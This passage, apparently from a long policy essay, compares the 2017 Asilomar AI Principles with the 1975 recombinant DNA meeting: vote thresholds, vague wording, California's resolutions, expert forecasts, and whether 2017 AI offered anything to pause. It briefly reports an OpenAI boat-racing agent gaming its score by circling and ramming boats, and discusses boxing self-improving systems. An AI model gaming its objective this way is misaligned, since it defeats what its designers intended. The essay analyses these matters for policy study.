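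FLI's account omits two details that would help in judging how much the threshold mattered. The first is whether the organisers chose 90% before or after they saw the results. If they announced it in advance, people at the tables had a reason to soften their proposals, whereas a threshold chosen afterwards could only have removed principles from the list. The second is how many people answered the final survey. If FLI's 90% of "the conference participants" means 90% of everyone who attended, anyone who didn't fill in the survey counted the same as someone who rejected every principle.

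### Could the companies have blocked a clause?

Conn's programme lists employers for most of the speakers. By those labels, at least 21 attendees worked for a company or for OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory. Seventeen were at companies, including Google, DeepMind, Facebook, IBM, Apple and Baidu, and four at OpenAI. Some of the 17 also had university posts, and a few, such as Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn, worked for companies that did not focus mainly on AI.

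The true number was higher, because many people on the attendee list have no employer beside their names. They include Larry Page of Google, and Ilya Sutskever and Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI. Adding just these three brings the total to 24.

If all 146 people in FLI's attendance count voted, a principle needed 132 votes, so 15 refusals would have blocked it. The published attendee list has about 157 names, which would raise the number of refusals needed to 16. Under either count, the 17 company employees could have blocked any proposed principle by voting together, even without the OpenAI employees.

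Google alone came fairly close to having a veto. It owned DeepMind, and together they had at least ten people at the conference, counting Page.

There is no evidence that the companies' employees voted together, and some were unlikely to join a campaign against safety rules. Viktoriya Krakovna worked at DeepMind but had also helped found FLI. Elon Musk, who counts among the 17 because of Tesla and SpaceX, had paid for much of the research celebrated at the conference. Dario Amodei of OpenAI and Shane Legg of DeepMind sat on a panel about how technical research could improve the chances of a good outcome.

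The rule also gave the companies no special power. Any 15 or 16 people could have blocked a clause, such as company employees or professors who thought talk of superintelligence was a distraction. An organiser who wanted a long list of agreed principles had to keep almost everybody happy.

### Near-unanimity did not make the 1975 rules vague

The 90% threshold alone probably does not explain why the 2017 principles are so general, because the statement from the biologists' meeting also had overwhelming support and contained many specific requirements.

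Berg and colleagues counted 134 participants in 1975 who did not represent the news media. If all of them voted and five were against, about 96% supported the statement, which would easily have passed under FLI's rule. The statement nevertheless specified which experiments needed air locks or weakened bacteria, so a group of about 150 people can agree almost unanimously on something definite.

But the biologists' statement won 96% of the vote without needing 90% to pass, so the handful of people who disliked the text could not threaten to block it. Some who had doubts may have gone along with a result they expected anyway. If 15 of them had known they could block the statement, they might have held out for changes, and the final version might have been milder. The 1975 vote shows that near-unanimous support for detailed rules is possible, but not that the rules would have survived bargaining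 under a 90% requirement.

The biologists also had a way to compromise. Berg recalled in 2008 that the suggestion to estimate the risk of each type of experiment, and make the precautions stricter as the risk rose, "turned the debate around." Peterson, who quotes him, explains that participants could then consider a range of options, including keeping the moratorium for some experiments, instead of choosing between stopping everything and allowing everything. Someone who thought the fears were exaggerated could accept strict rules for the most dangerous experiments in return for light rules for others.

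Each of the 2017 principles was a short statement of a general aim, which left much less room for that kind of trade. Under Principle 21, for example, the risks of AI require mitigation efforts "commensurate with their expected impact." This is close to the biologists' rule that containment should match the estimated risk. Lin asked Conn what "commensurate" meant, since one could measure a risk by its probability, the damage it would do, or the product of the two. The biologists had argued about similar questions for days and ended up with a list of experiments and the precautions for each.

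### What happened if nobody agreed

The two meetings also differed in what would have happened if the participants had agreed on nothing. The biologists' pause would have stayed in force, while AI research would have carried on as before.

The default, meaning what happens if a proposal fails, can change how a person votes even if their preferences stay the same. A researcher might most want to work without rules, tolerate working under them, and hate to stop altogether. At the 1975 meeting, voting against the statement meant keeping the pause, so this researcher would have had good reason to vote for the rules. The same researcher would have had good reason to reject a strict clause at the 2017 meeting, because work would simply continue without it.

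In 1975, the people who wanted restrictions already had a pause and could ask for something in return for lifting it. Those who wanted restrictions in 2017 had nothing to trade, and under the 90% rule they needed votes from people who would lose nothing by refusing.

This argument is an inference from how the two meetings were set up, and none of the main accounts of either meeting makes it. Blue and Hogan come close in noting that the biologists' moratorium came before their meeting, whereas the call for an AI pause came years after the 2017 conference. However, they use this difference only to compare the two processes, and don't discuss how it might have affected the voting.

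The evidence from 1975 only partly supports the inference. Peterson reports that some participants were reluctant to describe any experiment as hazardous because they feared turning the moratorium into a permanent ban. They did take the default seriously, but it made them want to play down the hazards, which would tend to produce weaker rules. Peterson also found pressure in the other direction, because other participants thought governments might ban the research unless scientists showed that they took the dangers seriously.

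James Watson's vote is harder to explain. He wanted the pause to end without strict rules, but he voted against the statement that would end it. Perhaps he knew it would pass anyway and used his vote to protest. He may also have thought that a voluntary pause would soon collapse if the meeting failed. If many others had thought so, the prospect of the pause continuing would have put much less pressure on them to agree.

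The default therefore helps explain why biologists who disliked rules accepted some. It does less to explain why the rules were so detailed, which had more to do with the specialists' preparation and the idea of matching precautions to risks.

Someone also had to create the default, and Berg's committee did so with a letter in 1974. The letter did not need the approval of 90% of biologists, and might well have failed to get it. Peterson writes that even some members of the committee felt a moratorium would infringe on scientists' right to design their own research.

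A vote from the previous year suggests how a larger group might have reacted. After Boyer described his enzyme at the New Hampshire conference in June 1973, the organisers set aside half an hour the next morning to discuss the hazards. Many participants had already gone home, so the organisers later sent a draft letter to everyone who had attended. Respondents strongly supported sending it to the National Academy of Sciences, but only a slim majority wanted to publish it in *Science*. Although the letter only asked for a study of the hazards, a 90% rule would have kept it out of the journal.

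FLI knew it could also put forward a controversial proposal in an open letter. It had produced two after its 2015 conference, one on beneficial AI and one on autonomous weapons. An open letter has no threshold to meet, because people who disagree with it don't sign. Blue and Hogan recount that FLI used an open letter again in March 2023 to call for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4.

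## What the 23 principles ask people to do

The principles that passed the 90% vote, and that signatories endorsed, assume that AI research will continue. In the preamble, the Future of Life Institute wrote that AI's "continued development, guided by the following principles," would offer "amazing opportunities." The biologists' 1975 statement was also about how to continue research, but a biologist could use it to find out whether a particular experiment was prohibited or needed a sealed laboratory. An AI researcher could learn much less from the 2017 list about what to do in their day-to-day work.

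### Three groups of principles

FLI put five principles under research issues, thirteen under ethics and values, and five under longer-term issues.

The research principles (1–5) cover how people fund and run the field. Researchers should aim for "beneficial intelligence," and investment in AI should come with funding for research on using it well. Principle 2's examples of such research include how to stop AI systems from malfunctioning or getting hacked, and how to keep people's resources and sense of purpose as automation spreads. Researchers should also have a healthy exchange with policy-makers, trust one another and avoid racing.

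The ethics and values principles (6–18) mostly describe what AI systems should be like. The systems should be safe throughout their working lives, and if one causes harm, people should be able to find out why. Other principles cover privacy, sharing the wealth AI creates, and letting humans choose which decisions to hand over to AI. The last concerns an arms race in autonomous weapons.

The longer-term principles (19–23) are about AI systems much more capable than those of 2017. Under principle 23, superintelligence "should only be developed" for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. Read literally, this rules out building it for the benefit of one country or company. Lin called this perhaps the most ambitious principle and told Conn that the hard part would be working out which ethical values people share.

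Nineteen of the 23 principles use the word "should". Three use "must": principle 13, on personal data and liberty, principle 21, on risks, and principle 22, on self-improving systems. Some of the firmest wording therefore applies to systems that nobody had built. Principle 9 uses neither word and calls designers and builders "stakeholders" in the moral implications of their work. Only a few of the principles identify who should act.

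### Four questions for a rule

To follow a rule, a researcher needs to know what activity it covers, what condition triggers it and who must act. Anyone considering ignoring it will also want to know the consequences. The table covers these four points for the six principles that come closest to restraining research and for one clause of the statement that Berg and colleagues published in 1975.

| Text | Activity | Condition that triggers action | Responsible party | Consequence for breach |
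|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, Race Avoidance | Cutting corners on unspecified safety standards | None | Teams developing AI systems | None |
| 18, AI Arms Race | An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons | None | Nobody | None |
| 19, Capability Caution | Making strong assumptions about AI's limits | Lack of consensus | "We" | None |
| 20, Importance | None; covers "advanced AI" in general | None | Nobody | None |
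| 21, Risks | None; covers any risk from AI | The existence of a risk | Nobody | None |
| 22, Recursive Self-Improvement | Creating systems designed to improve or copy themselves | The process could lead to rapid growth | Nobody | None |
| 1975 clause on large cultures | Growing over 10 litres of culture whose recombinant DNA could make a harmful product | Applies until better containment is available | Individual scientists, under a later section | None |

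The last column is empty in every row. Gizmodo Australia wrote in 2017 that developers could violate the AI principles "and face no consequences." The same was true of the biologists' statement when its organisers published it. The two texts differ much more in the other columns.

### The two principles about racing

Principles 5 and 18 are both about races, the first between companies developing AI and the second in weapons. The Future of Life Institute (2017) explained in a note that principle 18 covers only lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack people without a human decision.

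Principle 5 is the only one of the six to place a duty on a specific group, the teams developing AI systems. They should "actively cooperate" to avoid cutting corners on safety standards. But AI had no agreed safety standards in 2017, so a team could not check whether it or a rival had fallen short. It would also have had a strong reason not to check carefully. Conn (2017) explained in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* that whoever makes a breakthrough first can expect money, prestige and market power.

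Lin thought this kind of cooperation would need a shared professional culture, which AI did not have. Architects and lawyers need training and a licence, he told Conn, whereas anyone who can write code is effectively a programmer. A code of ethics would be hard to impose on a profession with no clear membership.

Principle 18 has a clearer subject, because people can at least argue about whether a particular weapon is autonomous. It also covers an arms race that was already happening. Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, told the Future of Life Institute that militaries around the world were in one "already, today," using what he called "stupid AI." Stefano Ermon of Stanford said he did not want his contributions to help anyone develop weapons.

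A sentence asking AI researchers to refuse work on such weapons would have turned Ermon's wish into a rule that specified what to avoid and who should avoid it. The published wording is only that an arms race "should be avoided." So the vagueness of the technology can't fully explain the vague wording. The drafters may have thought governments should decide, or a stronger sentence may have been unable to win 90% of the vote.

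The drafters were also fairly precise in Principle 8, under which an autonomous system involved in a judicial decision should give a satisfactory explanation that a competent human authority can audit. The principle specifies a use of AI, a standard and someone to check it, though still no penalty. Courts were an easier subject than superintelligence because people already knew what a judicial decision was and who might review one.

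### Caution, importance and risk

Principles 19–21 (Capability Caution, Importance and Risks) are about how seriously people should take advanced AI. A laboratory could follow Capability Caution without changing any of its experiments, because it only has to avoid strong assumptions about how far AI can go.

Under the Importance principle, people should plan for and manage advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources," because it could bring a profound change in the history of life on Earth. The drafters did not define "advanced." Kay Firth-Butterfield, who ran the group AI-Austin, told the Future of Life Institute that she expected profound change even before AI was advanced. If she was right, anyone who waited for "advanced" AI before planning would be too late.

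The Risks principle is stronger because it says that catastrophic or existential risks "must be subject to planning and mitigation efforts." But its key word is again "commensurate." To show the trouble this can cause, Lin gave Conn the example of a disaster that would affect everyone in the world but has only a 0.000001% chance of happening. That is one in a hundred million, so if the disaster would kill all of the roughly 7.5 billion people alive in 2017, the expected number of deaths is 75.

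Someone who cares mainly about probability would ignore this risk, while someone who looks only at the possible damage would put it ahead of almost everything else. Multiplying the two would make it equivalent to an accident that kills 75 people, or many more if the calculation includes people who would otherwise have been born later. Lin worried that such large numbers would make the calculation unreliable and mislead people about what to do.

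In 1975, Berg and colleagues also called for "a commensurate scale of containment," while admitting that estimating the risks would be "difficult and intuitive at first." The word "commensurate" was less of a problem for them because they went on to define the scale.

The 2017 list has no such scale, so people can draw opposite conclusions from it. One reader of the Risks principle might consider a few more research grants a commensurate response, while another might accept only a halt. FLI quoted the Importance principle in its 2023 letter calling for a pause.

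### Why principle 22 comes closest to a containment rule

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves its own design, uses the better design to find further improvements, and so on. Principle 22 requires "strict safety and control measures" for systems designed to do this, or to copy themselves, "in a manner that could lead to rapidly increasing quality or quantity."

This principle has the same basic form as the biologists' rules, which required certain precautions for certain kinds of work. It identifies a class of systems, gives a reason for singling them out, and makes precautions compulsory. None of the other 22 principles does all three. Like most of the 1975 rules, it allows the work to go ahead, so even a finished version would have been a containment rule rather than a pause.

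The principle leaves several terms undefined, though. A laboratory in 2017 might have had a program that proposed changes to its own learning method, tested them and kept the ones that helped. The program would be improving itself, but if a member of staff had to approve each change, it isn't obvious that the process would count as recursive. Someone would also have to judge whether it could lead to a rapid increase in quality, and the principle gives no figure for "rapidly" and no way to measure "quality."

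Experts disagreed on that point. According to Conn, a panel of about seven researchers at the workshop before the conference discussed whether recursive self-improvement would lead to a "fast takeoff, slow takeoff or no takeoff." Someone who expected no takeoff could sincerely decide that principle 22 did not apply to any system.

The word "designed" leaves another gap. The principle as written would not cover a system that was built for some other purpose but turned out to be good at improving AI systems. The biologists mostly avoided this problem because they classified experiments by their materials.

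If the laboratory decided that its program was covered, it would then need to know which measures were strict enough. Strict measures could have meant anything from running the program on a disconnected computer to getting an outside committee's permission for each test. The 1975 statement, by contrast, told biologists when to wear gloves and when to shower on the way out.

The principle also doesn't specify whether the programmer, the company, a professional body or a government should make these judgements, and each would probably give a different answer. Gizmodo Australia similarly wrote that the challenge would lie in implementing the safeguards and keeping the machine "in bounds."

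### What made the 1975 clause usable

The clause on large cultures comes from a paragraph headed "Experiments to be Deferred." A biologist could apply the clause's 10-litre limit by checking the size of the flask, although deciding whether a product was harmful took more judgement. The same paragraph covers DNA from highly dangerous disease organisms. For these, Berg and colleagues relied on an existing classification from the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare, so a biologist could look up the organism. AI researchers had no official list of dangerous systems to use in 2017.

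The paragraph also explains how a deferral could end. The experiments were too dangerous "at this time," given the bacteria, vectors and laboratories then available, so better containment would be a reason to reconsider them. None of the six AI principles describes conditions for ending a deferral.

The organisers also required the lead scientist on each project to tell staff about the hazards before work began, and each investigator to decide whether an experiment needed more containment than the statement suggested.

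The clause lacked a penalty, which the NIH later supplied through its grants. To do the same for principle 22, a funder would first have had to define a self-improving system and decide which measures it needed. Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics* similarly concluded in 2023 that AI needed industry-wide agreement on which kinds of research were hazardous and how to limit them.

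This gives some support to the view that there was little in AI to pause in 2017. It isn't conclusive, because FLI was not trying to write laboratory rules, and the wording on weapons suggests that the drafters sometimes asked for less than they could have.

### Motherhood and apple pie

FLI published the list in January. In a *Guardian* article on 1 February, *It's time for some messy, democratic discussions about the future of AI*, Stilgoe and Maynard (2017) called the principles "good stuff" but "all rather Motherhood and Apple Pie," meaning that nobody could object to them. They thought the text lacked substance and did too little to hold anyone accountable.

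Jack Stilgoe studies science policy at University College London, and Andrew Maynard runs a laboratory on risk and innovation at Arizona State University. Maynard is on FLI's list of conference attendees, so he was criticising the product of a meeting he had attended.

Blue and Hogan later raised more specific objections to the substance of the principles. They argue that principle 1 is wrong to contrast "undirected" with "beneficial" intelligence, since something undirected can still do good and something tightly controlled can do harm. They also object that principle 12 gives people rights over the data they generate but doesn't mention data that others collect about them. Both points are fair, though neither has much to do with whether the principles could have restrained research.

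That November, the Future of Life Institute invited its two *Guardian* critics onto its podcast for the episode *Balancing the Risks of Future Technologies with Andrew Maynard and Jack Stilgoe* (2017). Stilgoe said that when scientists meet to assess risks, they tend to frame them in ways that lead to technical solutions. In discussions of superintelligence, he said, the answer was normally "more AI not less AI," with engineers in charge rather than politicians. He was more hopeful about autonomous weapons, because campaigners had recognised that the people who control armed forces needed to act.

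Maynard described technologists who told him they worried about where AI might lead but believed they could solve the problems without telling anyone else. They feared that an alarmed public would delay their research. He thought they should give up some control, partly because people get angry when they find out about a danger after the fact.

Neither critic on the podcast wanted to halt AI research. Maynard was wary of spending millions on a hypothetical problem with superintelligence while neglecting biased algorithms. He insisted that people who ask difficult questions are not necessarily "trying to stop progress." Both critics wanted more people to have a say in AI, which could have produced tighter rules but would not necessarily have led to a pause.

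### The case for having the list anyway

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had said from the start that it was offering goals to aim for. It told its subscribers that the organisers hoped the principles would provide "material for vigorous discussion," and it later published a series of articles about individual principles. Walsh called the list "just a start" and "a work in progress." The principles include no penalties, which is consistent with their purpose as goals and a starting point for discussion.

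Lin saw value in combining the earlier proposals into what he called a "best-of-breed" set. He also argued that a norm can work without a law behind it. In an interview with Gizmodo Australia, he gave the example of the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel landmines. The United States had not signed the treaty but, he said, followed it anyway because breaking such a strong norm would hurt the country politically.

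The landmine example supports specific norms better than general ones. Other governments can tell whether an army has laid a landmine, so they know when to condemn it. It is much harder to condemn a company for failing to manage advanced AI with commensurate care. Lin told Conn that principles were "much better than nothing" and might postpone a disaster, but that people would be "in for a rough ride" if they relied on them as the main defence.

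### What a signature meant

The Future of Life Institute invited visitors to its website to "demonstrate your support" by adding their names. Signing did not oblige them to change a project, report to anyone or refuse any kind of work. The institute also described no procedure on the page for removing signatories who ignored the principles.

Signatures came in quickly and then slowed. Gizmodo Australia reported nearly 2,300 shortly after publication, including 880 from AI and robotics researchers. The website's counter later reached 5,720. Fewer than 1,800 of those were from researchers, according to figures a California legislative committee gave in 2023.

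The signatories included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Jeff Dean of Google, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Stephen Hawking. In 2018, FLI was careful to write that "AI research leaders" at Google DeepMind, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI had endorsed the principles. Hassabis's signature was an important sign of what he believed, but it did not bind DeepMind.

### California's endorsement

The California legislature also endorsed the principles in a resolution. Kevin Kiley, a member of the State Assembly, led the effort to pass it. Plural Policy's legislation-tracking page, *ACR 215* (2018), lists 73 sponsors. The Assembly passed the resolution on 25 June 2018 and the Senate on 30 August, with no votes against in either house.

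The California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) reprints the whole list and "expresses its support" for the principles as "guiding values" for developing AI and for related public policy. Its only instruction is for the Assembly's chief clerk to send copies to the resolution's author. As a concurrent resolution, it records the opinion of both houses but does not create a law, and it places no duties on companies or state agencies.

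The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) announced that the state had "unanimously adopted legislation," but acknowledged that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations." Kiley said the endorsement would help "reinforce California's competitive edge" in AI. A politician who wanted his state to move faster could therefore support the principles as easily as someone worried about an AI race.

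California's legislators could have based a binding law on some of the principles, perhaps the one on courts, but they chose to express support instead.

In 2023 another Assembly member, Hoover, proposed almost the same resolution. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023) described the list as "not legally binding" but just as relevant as it had been in 2017, even though AI had changed enormously. The principles are so general that little in them can go out of date. By contrast, the NIH had replaced the biologists' far more detailed statement within a year and a half.

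Nobody registered support for or opposition to the new resolution with the committee. The Assembly passed it 74–0 that August and sent it to the Senate, which referred it to its judiciary committee. Plural Policy's *ACR 96* (2023) shows no later step.

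## Whether AI in 2017 offered anything specific to pause

The gaps in the principles may simply reflect the state of AI at the time. If nobody knew how to build the machines that most worried FLI, FLI would have struggled to tell a laboratory which research to stop.

### What AI could do in January 2017

The most famous AI system at the time was AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that played the board game Go. According to Metz, even top researchers had thought a machine would need another decade to master the game. Two weeks before DeepMind unveiled AlphaGo in January 2016, Yann LeCun said such a program was unlikely to exist. A few months later, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the best player of the previous ten years.

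AlphaGo could play only Go. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) estimates that it needed perhaps a hundred million practice games against itself, about 2,000 times as many games as Lee had probably played in his life.

Other systems were just as specialised. In the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview*, Weld pointed out that computers already beat people at chess and at spotting credit card fraud, and he expected them to drive better than most people before long. Each of these skills needed its own program. There was no general-purpose language model that people could ask for an essay, a piece of software or a legal summary. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in June 2017, five months after the conference.

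MIRI reported in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) that White House officials saw a "broad chasm" between the narrow AI of the day and a system that could match people at any mental task. The officials agreed with private-sector experts that nobody would build such a system for decades at least.

### How far away researchers thought human-level AI was

In May and June 2016, Katja Grace, who also wrote the study of the 1975 conference, led a survey of machine-learning researchers. Her team contacted 1,634 people who had published at two of the field's leading conferences the year before, and 352 of them (21%) replied. The invitation did not mention the survey's subject, so that people with strong views about it would be no more likely to answer than others.

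Grace and colleagues asked respondents when they expected "high-level machine intelligence," defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." Half the respondents gave the number of years until they thought there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of this. The other half gave the chance of it happening by certain dates. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which gave a 50% chance within 45 years, or by about 2061, and a 10% chance within nine years.

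Earlier surveys had asked only for the year in which a given chance would be reached. When the 2016 survey asked the question that way, the median date for a 50% chance was 2057, according to *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), a fuller account of the results by AI Impacts, which ran the survey.

The wording of the question greatly affected the answers. Some respondents considered several specific jobs and then estimated when machines would be able to do every job, rather than every task. The table gives the median answers.

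| Question | Every task | Every job |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance | 40 | 90 |
| Chance within 20 years | 10% | 0.01% |

These answers contradict each other. A machine that can do every task can do every job, so the date for jobs cannot be later than the date for tasks. Even on tasks alone, people who estimated when the chance would reach 50% typically said 40 years, while people who estimated the chance within 40 years typically said 30%. Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years on average, compared with 74 years for those who had studied in North America.

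Such unstable answers are poor evidence of when human-level AI would arrive. Respondents also thought AI would need about 43 years to routinely do publishable mathematical research on its own. Yet in November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, as Williams reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The survey is still good evidence of what researchers believed just before the Asilomar conference, when most of them thought human-level AI was decades away.

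That belief affected how urgent the danger seemed. The survey included part of Stuart Russell's argument that highly advanced AI might be dangerous. About 70% of respondents thought he had described at least a moderately important problem, but 63% thought that working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field. A typical researcher might therefore have agreed with Russell and still seen no reason to change their research.

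### Self-improving systems

Principle 22 specifically covers AI that improves or copies itself, an obvious candidate for a pause. But nobody in 2017 had a system that could do the work of an AI researcher and design a better version of itself. In the survey, the median estimate for reaching a 50% chance of automating that job was 50 years.

Many experts also doubted that self-improvement would lead to a sudden jump in AI capability. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) quotes a 2008–09 panel of the field's main American association, which reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion." The panel's co-chairs, Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, sat on the scientific committee of the 2017 conference. Half of the survey's respondents thought the argument for such an explosion had a 40% chance or less of being broadly correct.

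An outside inspector would have had trouble recognising the dangerous kind of self-improvement. AlphaGo got better by playing against itself, so an inspector who took "self-improvement" literally might have stopped it, even though it was only getting better at Go. The worrying case was a program that got better at designing AI, and an inspector would have needed some way to measure that improvement.

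Researchers used the term "boxing" for containment, which meant keeping an AI system cut off from the outside world. In Conn's *Roman Yampolskiy Interview* (2017), Yampolskiy listed it among the problems still to be solved. A laboratory could disconnect a computer from the internet, much as a biologist could seal a room, but someone would eventually read the system's output and perhaps act on it, and advice from a very capable system might itself do harm. AI researchers also had no equivalent of the biologists' weakened bacteria, since a program that could run on one computer could usually run on another of the same type.

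A broad pause on self-modifying programs would also have affected safety research. Conn's programme for the grant holders' workshop includes a group of talks on verification, "safe self-modification" and complexity. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* suggests experiments on simple systems that develop worrying subgoals. To avoid stopping this work, anyone drafting a pause would have had to distinguish harmless self-modification from the dangerous kind, which nobody had yet seen.

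### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons are a much better candidate for a pause because military work on them was already under way. Toby Walsh told the Future of Life Institute that the American military was experimenting with swarms of drones. He feared harms that did not depend on any breakthrough: that the first weapons would be unable to tell soldiers from civilians, and that despots and terrorists would get hold of them.

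A breach would have been harder to recognise. A drone that waits for a person to approve each attack can look exactly like one that doesn't, because the difference may lie in the software. Weld complained that the principle on weapons had no "operational form." If two countries were racing, he said, each could blame the other while making its own weapons more accurate.

Containment could have meant requiring a human decision before every attack. That would restrict how armies use weapons but leave most of the underlying research alone. Software that recognises people in images can guide a weapon or help a car avoid pedestrians. Stefano Ermon could not have kept his techniques out of weapons by avoiding any one experiment.

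Researchers in 2017 could still have refused to work on weapons projects, so the claim that AI offered nothing specific to pause is false if it includes weapons. But this would not have been much of a research pause, because armies and their contractors did much of the work. It would also have done nothing about superintelligence, which took up a whole afternoon of the conference. The biologists at the 1975 Asilomar conference had kept weapons off their agenda and still had their own laboratory experiments to restrict.

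### Large training runs

Training is the stage at which a computer uses examples or practice to adjust an AI system's internal settings until the system does its task well. FLI's 2023 letter used GPT-4 as the threshold for a pause on training, but there was no comparable system to use as a threshold in 2017.

Researchers already knew that computing power mattered. Survey respondents estimated how much less progress AI would have made if the cost of computing had fallen by a factor of 5 over the previous decade, instead of the actual factor of 20. The median answer in AI Impacts' results was 50% less. The median was the same for halving progress in algorithms, and lower for halving the hours researchers worked. Someone at the conference could therefore have proposed a limit on computation based on what researchers already believed about its role in progress.

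Such a limit would also have been fairly easy to check with a laboratory's cooperation, because computation can be counted. The biologists' 10-litre limit was similar in this way, but it applied only to cultures with a potentially harmful product. In 2017 nobody had a good way to relate the amount of computation to danger.

Weld said that AlphaGo, which had needed a vast amount of practice, could not hurt anyone. He also mentioned an automated trading system at Knight Capital that was much less intelligent but lost $440 million in 45 minutes. A limit on the largest training runs would probably have covered AlphaGo but not the trading system. Weld concluded that the immediate risk depended less on a system's intelligence than on how much power it had to act and what limits people had put on it.

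Containing a large training run might have meant keeping the finished system off public networks until someone had tested it. But the testers would have needed to know what to look for. A Go program either wins or loses, and its moves can't affect anything outside the game.

A laboratory's aims would have been no better a basis for deciding what to pause. Metz writes that OpenAI explicitly aimed to create superintelligence safely, and that leaders at both OpenAI and DeepMind saw the self-learning methods behind AlphaGo as a path towards it. A pause on trying to build superintelligence would have covered both companies' ambitions, but it would have been much less clear whether it covered a particular experiment with a video game, which a university might also have been running for other reasons.

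### The biologists did not know either

Uncertainty was the biologists' main reason for stopping in the 1970s, but in the argument so far it is a reason why nobody could pause AI.

After the New Hampshire conference, Singer and Soll (1973) warned the National Academy of Sciences that biologists might "eventually" create new kinds of viruses with unpredictable effects. A year later, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) acknowledged that there were few experimental data on the hazards. Berg and colleagues, who organised the 1975 meeting, wrote that "it is this ignorance that has compelled us" to recommend considerable caution.

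Grace compared the two fields in 2015 and concluded that the dangers of recombinant DNA were not obviously easier to assess than those of AI. In both cases people had to reason about unfamiliar subjects, often outside their own expertise, and others called their fears speculative. She also found that many people in the 1970s thought a disaster very improbable, but they could support a pause without expecting one.

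The 2016 survey strengthens this objection. The average forecast gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2025. If it did arrive, the median respondent saw a 5% chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction. AlphaGo had just shown that expert forecasts could be off by ten years. Someone who thought like Berg's committee might have found these numbers alarming enough to act on.

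One reply is that the biologists could at least name the experiment and explain how it might hurt people. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues pointed out that *E. coli* can exchange genes with other bacteria, including ones that cause disease, so the new DNA might spread from a laboratory worker's gut into bacteria, plants and animals elsewhere. Biologists already knew that several of these steps were possible, but not how likely the whole sequence was or what the DNA would do once it had spread.

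AI researchers in 2017 could also describe how their work might lead to harm. Anca Dragan of Berkeley told the Future of Life Institute that an immediate risk was "unwanted, surprising behavior," because people are bad at specifying what they want an AI system to do. Metz describes a harmless example from OpenAI, where researchers trained a program to score points in a boat-racing game and it did so by spinning in circles, hitting walls and ramming other boats. A more powerful system with a badly chosen goal might cause real damage in the same way.

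The reply is therefore wrong if it means that nobody in AI could explain how harm might happen. It is more convincing if it means that AI had no distinct set of experiments to pause. The biologists had deferred experiments that used particular ingredients, so they could leave those ingredients out and carry on with other work. Dragan's problem of badly specified goals could arise in almost any program with a goal. Pausing work on all such programs would have stopped much of the field, including research on how to specify goals better.

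The biologists feared experiments that they could already do, whereas an AI failure like the boat going in circles could become catastrophic only in a machine far more capable than any that existed in 2017.

During their pause, the biologists could also study one of their biggest unknowns, whether laboratory bacteria could survive in the outside world, without making any of the deferred molecules. AI researchers who stopped work in 2017 would have had fewer ways to learn about the systems they feared. They could have worked on theory, but they would have had to build more capable systems to see how those systems behaved.

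Still, the biologists began without a specific list of experiments. Singer and Soll referred only to "certain of these hybrid molecules" and asked the Academy to set up a committee. Berg's committee produced the list a year later. FLI could have asked for a similar committee, and the vagueness of the danger in January 2017 doesn't explain why it didn't.

An AI committee would have had a harder job, because Singer and Soll were writing about a technique that biologists "presently" had. But it could have looked for warning signs instead of current experiments. For example, laboratories might have agreed to stop and consult one another once a program could do most of an AI researcher's job. This agreement would have required almost no sacrifice in 2017, when most researchers thought such a program was decades away. None of the 23 principles commits anyone to stop when AI reaches a particular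 ability. The state of the technology is therefore a better explanation for the lack of an immediate pause than for the lack of a plan to pause later.

### What the signatories were afraid of

A committee would also have had to agree on which danger it was trying to prevent, and people who signed the principles disagreed about what to worry about and how soon. They mostly agreed that superintelligence was possible. Metz reports that when all nine members of the superintelligence panel were asked this, everyone said yes except Elon Musk, whose "no" the audience took as a joke.

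Yampolskiy was among the most worried. He told Conn that it was "impossible to over-prepare" for human-level AI and that people would lose all control over superintelligent systems. He defended the Capability Caution principle by comparing AI safety with cryptography, where designers assume the worst case. He said "we will still be in great shape" if AI turned out to be less capable than feared.

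The essay *The capability caution principle and the principle of maximal awkwardness* makes a similar argument with the example of a new explosive. Someone testing it should not assume that it will be weak, and should stand as far away as possible. This is sensible advice when caution requires giving up little. It is less persuasive as an argument for a pause, because people would lose the benefits of the research if the fear turned out to be mistaken. Yampolskiy was talking about preparation and did not use the argument to call for a halt.

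Weld signed the same list but told his interviewer that he had been "a little bit torn." He didn't think people should spend much time worrying that AI would threaten humanity's existence. He was glad that some researchers studied general AI, but thought the conference had neglected problems that would arrive sooner. He wished it had spent more time on how to make AI systems explain their decisions. He also said many of the principles would be just as true of biotechnology or pesticides.

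Others agreed with Capability Caution for reasons unrelated to danger. Guruduth Banavar of IBM supported it because he did not want "artificial limits on how advanced AI can be," as Conn reported in *How Smart Can AI Get?* (2017). The same principle could be a warning about powerful AI to Yampolskiy and encouragement to build it to Banavar.

If Weld had listed work to restrict, he would probably have started with systems that could act in the world without supervision, such as trading programs, while Yampolskiy would have started with research towards general intelligence. A small committee could have avoided this conflict by including only people who shared Yampolskiy's fears, but it would still have had to decide which laboratories should stop building which programs in 2017.

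## What participants thought about slowing AI down

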